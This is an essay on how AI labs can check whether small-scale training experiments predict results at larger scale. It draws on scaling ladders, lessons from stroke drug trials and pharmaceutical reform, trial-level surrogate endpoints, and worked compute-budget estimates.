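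nanochat's public leaderboard has a simple version of this requirement. A change must cut the time needed to match GPT-2, and it must also work in nanochat models of other depths. The project's own history shows why that matters. Karpathy had tuned the batch size on a 12-layer model, which gave half a million tokens, but a 26-layer model did better with a million. Doubling the batch helped cut the record from 2.91 to 2.76 hours, and Karpathy replaced the fixed number with a rule that sets the batch size from the depth. However, the leaderboard times only models that match GPT-2, so it doesn't show whether a gain is growing or shrinking. DataComp-LM, a public contest in choosing training data, goes further, with separate competitions for models from about 400 million to 7 billion parameters.

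AI companies say that they test ideas in increasingly large runs and advance the ones that do well, and their spending fits this. But a forecaster would need to know how many ideas were tested at each scale, how many advanced, and how often the ranking changed from one scale to the next. Companies rarely publish this information. MiniMax's account of its hybrid attention model is a useful exception, though it describes a single failure.

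### Keeping some conditions out of the search

A ladder tests whether a result depends on scale, but the result may also depend on the dataset or the model family. Biologists have a similar problem with laboratory conditions. A laboratory that keeps temperature, diet and handling identical gets less noisy results, but they may hold only under its own conditions. Another laboratory can be just as careful under slightly different conditions and get a different answer. *External validity in translational biomedicine* (Dirnagl, Bannach-Brown and McCann, 2021) describes this as the "standardization fallacy". It recommends varying the conditions on purpose and getting results from at least two independent laboratories before a treatment goes to patients.

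An automated research agent that always uses one dataset, one architecture and one type of chip may find improvements that work only in that setup. It would be better to search on two or three datasets and keep another dataset, another model family and at least one larger scale out of the search. The agent shouldn't see the held-out scores. If it tests 50 variants at the held-out scale and keeps the best, that scale has become part of the search, and the lab needs a new one for an unbiased estimate.

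It also helps to change one thing at a time, which Anthropic's weak-to-strong trial on Claude Sonnet 4 did not do. With two datasets and two model sizes, a lab can test all four combinations. If the gain disappears only on the new dataset, at both model sizes, then size isn't the problem. If it disappears only when both change, testing each change separately would have missed the failure.

The lab should record the conditions under which each finding held, including the model size, tokens per parameter, batch size, numerical precision, text length, dataset, and number of passes over the data. A program can compare this record with the plan for the next large run and list everything outside the tested range. If a lab validated a data filter in runs that made at most two passes over the data, and the next run will make 12, the lab should retest the filter with 12 passes. It can do this on a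 small model by shrinking the dataset.

These precautions are sensible, but there is little evidence on how much they help. Dirnagl and colleagues know of no validated tool for assessing external validity in animal research. They add that many of the measures they recommend have not been shown prospectively to improve translation to humans.

### What drug research gained from better tests

A better test sometimes makes a whole field of research practical. Scannell and colleagues give the example of drugs that attack the hepatitis C virus directly. These drugs were impractical to develop until researchers invented replicons, pieces of viral RNA that copy themselves reliably in cell cultures. Companies could then screen and improve compounds against something close to the real target. However, this is a success chosen in hindsight, and most improvements to a test have smaller effects.

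The Stroke Preclinical Assessment Network (SPAN), funded by the US National Institutes of Health, set out to make animal tests of stroke treatments much stricter. Lamb, Nagarkatti and colleagues (2026), in *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions*, describe how six laboratories tested six treatments on 2,615 mice and rats. The animals included aging mice, obese mice with high blood sugar, and rats with high blood pressure. A separate center assigned treatments at random, packed the drugs and placebos in identical vials, and sent videos of each animal's behavior to raters in other laboratories. (One treatment was a mechanical procedure, which the center couldn't disguise.)

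The network tested treatments in four stages and, after each of the first three, dropped any that met preset futility rules. It dropped none after the first stage, three after the second and two after the third. The remaining treatment, uric acid, passed the final test. Only uric acid needed the full set of experiments, which saved a great deal of work. *Uric Acid Stroke Cerebroprotection Transcended Sex, Age, and Comorbidities*, a 2025 paper on the same animals, concluded that the effect held in different groups.

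The network then tested uric acid again in SPAN2, as one of five candidates that had all helped animals in single-laboratory studies. None of the five passed, according to ISC (2026), the news site of the International Stroke Conference. The main measure had changed from the corner test, which records which way a rodent turns at a corner, to a set of nine tests of movement and sensation. Uric acid may improve one behavior and not the others, or its first success may have been luck. SPAN2 kept the corner test as a secondary measure, so comparing the corner-test results from the two trials would help show which explanation is right. An AI lab should likewise confirm a winner with new runs and more than one score.

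Neither network shows that stricter animal tests predict what happens in people. Patrick Lyden, who presented SPAN2, said it had possibly prevented more failed clinical trials, but checking this would require giving the rejected drugs to patients. An earlier human trial of uric acid found no overall benefit, as Bath and colleagues note. A successful large trial of the drug would be encouraging, and the review *Uric Acid* argues that it would confirm the value of SPAN's approach, but one drug can't establish how well the test ranks drugs in general.

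Another check would be to test in SPAN a treatment that works in people, and the drug loberamisal is now a candidate. In a trial of 998 stroke patients in China, also covered by ISC, 69.7% of those who received loberamisal had an excellent outcome after 90 days, compared with 56.3% on placebo. If SPAN rejected loberamisal, its rejections of other drugs would be weaker evidence that those drugs don't work in people. AI labs can run the same kind of check in every search by including changes whose large-scale effects they already know and checking that the proxy ranks them correctly.

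SPAN also found that making a test more realistic can make it worse. More than half of its aging mice died after the induced stroke, a far higher death rate than in elderly patients, and the laboratories couldn't reduce it. Lamb and colleagues doubt that using aging mice this way is practical for testing treatments. Realistic multi-step tasks pose a similar problem for very small language models, which nearly always fail them.

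The drug company AstraZeneca reformed its whole selection process rather than a single test. Under its "5R framework", it asked for stronger evidence about the biological target, how the drug behaves in the body, safety, and which patients would benefit. Managers also encouraged "truth seeking", in which teams look for reasons to stop a project as well as to continue it. The share of drug candidates that successfully completed phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in the following years.

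That is almost a fivefold improvement, but Filipova and colleagues point out that the reforms covered target validation, biomarkers, patient selection and safety testing, among other things, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the figures come from well-established targets and conventional types of drug, where prediction may be easier. It also reports that AstraZeneca's late-stage drugs had been failing more often than the industry average, so some improvement might have come without reform. The record is a reason to take the whole chain of decisions seriously, but it doesn't show which decision an AI lab should improve first.

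### Borrowing trial-level surrogacy from medicine

Medicine has a direct way to check surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. For example, blood pressure can stand in for heart attacks, and the time until a tumor grows can stand in for survival. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* distinguishes two associations that researchers should show. Individual-level association means that patients with better surrogate results also tend to have better outcomes. Trial-level association means that treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome.

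A correlation between a proxy and an outcome across individuals isn't enough to show that improving the proxy will improve the outcome. Patients whose tumors grow slowly may live longer whatever drug they receive, and a drug could slow a tumor without extending anyone's life. In machine learning, loss usually tracks benchmark scores across models, but a particular edit can lower the loss without improving the answers, as happened with the mixture-of-experts models that got worse at math.

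Researchers measure trial-level association by plotting many randomized trials, each as one point, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the real outcome on the other. They fit a line and report R², the share of the variation in real effects that the surrogate explains. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* ranks trial-level association above other kinds of evidence for deciding which treatments to pay for. The review *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* accepts a surrogate if its trial-level R² is at least 0.6, although *Surrogate endpoints in oncology* calls the cutoffs used by Germany's health technology institute arbitrary.

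Many surrogates do not predict the final outcome well. *Surrogate endpoints in advanced sarcoma trials* compared 15 pairs of treatment effects for each of several measures of tumor growth and found trial-level R² values of at most 0.60. These estimates are also uncertain because they rest on so few points. Assuming normality, an R² of 0.60 from 15 pairs is consistent with a true value from about 0.19 to 0.85.

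An AI lab can treat each idea as a trial. The lab measures each idea's gain on the proxy and at the target scale, then correlates the two gains across ideas to estimate the proxy's predictive validity, r. It should probably do this separately for optimizers, architectures and data filters. Medical surrogates can work for one class of drug and not another, and *Bayesian hierarchical meta-analytic methods for modeling surrogate relationships* develops ways to estimate such differences when each class has few trials.

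### Promoting some of the losers

The sample used to validate a proxy has to include ideas that scored poorly on it. An AI lab, unlike a drug company, can test such ideas at larger scale, and it will badly misjudge the proxy if it doesn't. Suppose the correlation between proxy scores and larger-scale results is 0.6 across all ideas, but the lab scales up only the tenth with the highest proxy scores. Those ideas have similar proxy scores, so chance differences matter more, and the correlation among them is only about 0.29. That figure is right for choosing among those ideas, but a lab that used it to judge the whole screen might abandon a useful proxy.

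A lab that tests only the winners at larger scale also can't tell how many good ideas the proxy rejected. Suppose it tests 1,000 edits on the proxy and promotes the best 20, along with 40 chosen at random from the other 980. Each of the 40 represents 24.5 edits, so the lab should give it a weight of 24.5 when calculating r. If two of the 40 help at the larger scale, the lab can estimate that the proxy rejected about 49 useful edits. The 95% interval is wide, roughly 6 to 166, but without the random sample the lab would have no estimate.

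A lab has to test many ideas to estimate r precisely. If it measures an r of 0.6 on 15 randomly chosen ideas, the true value could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.85. With 60 ideas, the range is 0.41 to 0.74. Scannell and colleagues say that confidently distinguishing an r of 0.5 from 0.7 would take hundreds of samples, even though they consider the practical difference enormous. They still argue for rough measurements, because a little information helps most when people know almost nothing.

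The lab can save compute by using the same baseline run for every idea at a given scale. If that run performs unusually badly by chance, every idea's measured gain will be too high by about the same factor. This distorts the average gain but hardly affects the correlation between proxy and target.

### What a four-rung ladder can buy

Suppose a lab has 8 × 10^22 FLOP for experiments. At the rental price and chip efficiencies used earlier, this would cost roughly $150,000 to $350,000. The lab builds four rungs and gives each a quarter of the budget. On every rung it spends ten runs on the baseline and ten on each idea, to allow for tuning and repeats:

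| Compute per run | Runs | Ideas tested |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 20,000 | 1,999 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 2,000 | 199 |
| 10^20 FLOP | 200 | 19 |
| 10^21 FLOP | 20 | 1 |

Only one idea completes the ladder. Suppose its measured gain is 1.3 on every rung, and the lab wants to know what it will be at 10^23 FLOP, two orders of magnitude higher. The answer depends on how precisely the lab measured the ratio between the two methods' reducible losses. If the scaling exponent is 0.05, an error of 0.5% in that ratio changes the gain by about 10%. The 95% intervals from a straight-line fit are:

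| Compute | 0.5% error on each rung | 1% error on each rung |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP (top rung) | 1.10 to 1.53 | 0.94 to 1.80 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.02 to 1.65 | 0.80 to 2.10 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.94 to 1.79 | 0.68 to 2.48 |

Even with the smaller error, the lab can't quite rule out that the idea would do harm at 10^23 FLOP. With the larger error, the idea could waste a third of the compute or help more than doubling the compute would. Frontier models are larger still, and Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 was trained with 5,000 times as much compute.

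There are two ways to narrow the range. Doing four times as many runs at every scale would halve the error and give a range of 1.11 to 1.53 at 10^23, but would use an extra three times the original budget. Adding a fifth scale at 10^22 would give 1.06 to 1.60 and use an extra two and a half times the original budget. The fifth scale is probably the better choice despite its wider interval, because extra runs at the old scales can't reveal a bend in the trend further up. All these intervals assume that the trend stays straight.

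This ladder also measures predictive validity poorly, because it tests only one idea at 10^21 FLOP, and a correlation can't be computed from one idea. The lab could instead use its 20 top-rung runs for one baseline and 19 randomly chosen ideas, with settings carried over from the lower rungs. If it then measured an r of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.20 to 0.83, and the lab would have no top-rung runs left to confirm the winner.

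The lab can use less compute by measuring how quickly r falls as the gap in scale widens. It can test a random sample of ideas at 10^16, 10^17, 10^18 and 10^19 FLOP, then correlate the gains at 10^19 with those at each smaller scale. If each tenfold step multiplies r by 0.85, for example, r would be about 0.44 across a gap of five steps. This is also an extrapolation, but it rests on dozens of ideas instead of one.

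### What the ladder costs, and which ideas it loses

A lab that uses a ladder can test about 2,000 ideas, compared with about 8,000 if it spent the whole budget at 10^18 FLOP. In the bell-curve selection model, testing the extra ideas would raise the expected true value of the top scorer by only about 10%. It is therefore reasonable to spend three quarters of the budget on finding out which of the leading ideas hold up. Doing so is less worthwhile if a few ideas are worth vastly more than the rest, or if the proxy is already known to be reliable for that type of change.

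More seriously, each rung eliminates ideas whose gains appear only at larger scale. A lab that promotes the top-scoring tenth of ideas would drop the invented method described earlier, whose gain is only 0.65 at 10^18 FLOP but rises by a factor of 1.23 with every tenfold increase in compute.

The lab could also run all 2,000 ideas at 10^16 and 10^17 FLOP, which would use less than 3% more compute and give it three data points for each idea. With a 10% error in each gain, the rising trend would be about three standard errors above zero. Even if none of the 2,000 ideas improved with scale, about three would show a trend that steep by chance, which is few enough to retest. In practice, the smallest models are the hardest to tune, so there would probably be larger errors and more false alarms.

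Of its 199 places on the second rung, the lab could then give perhaps 140 to the ideas with the highest scores, 30 to those with the steepest trends and 29 to ideas drawn at random. It could also use the results from the random ideas to measure r. If the random ideas do nearly as well as the high scorers, the lab should stop relying on the first rung and spend that compute on higher rungs.

Some ideas, such as training a model to reason at length, may give no useful signal in any small-scale run, so there is no trend to extrapolate. A lab has to choose these ideas based on the arguments for them, and test them on the smallest model that can sometimes do the task. It might reserve a fixed share of its larger runs for them, since they will never be selected on small-scale scores.
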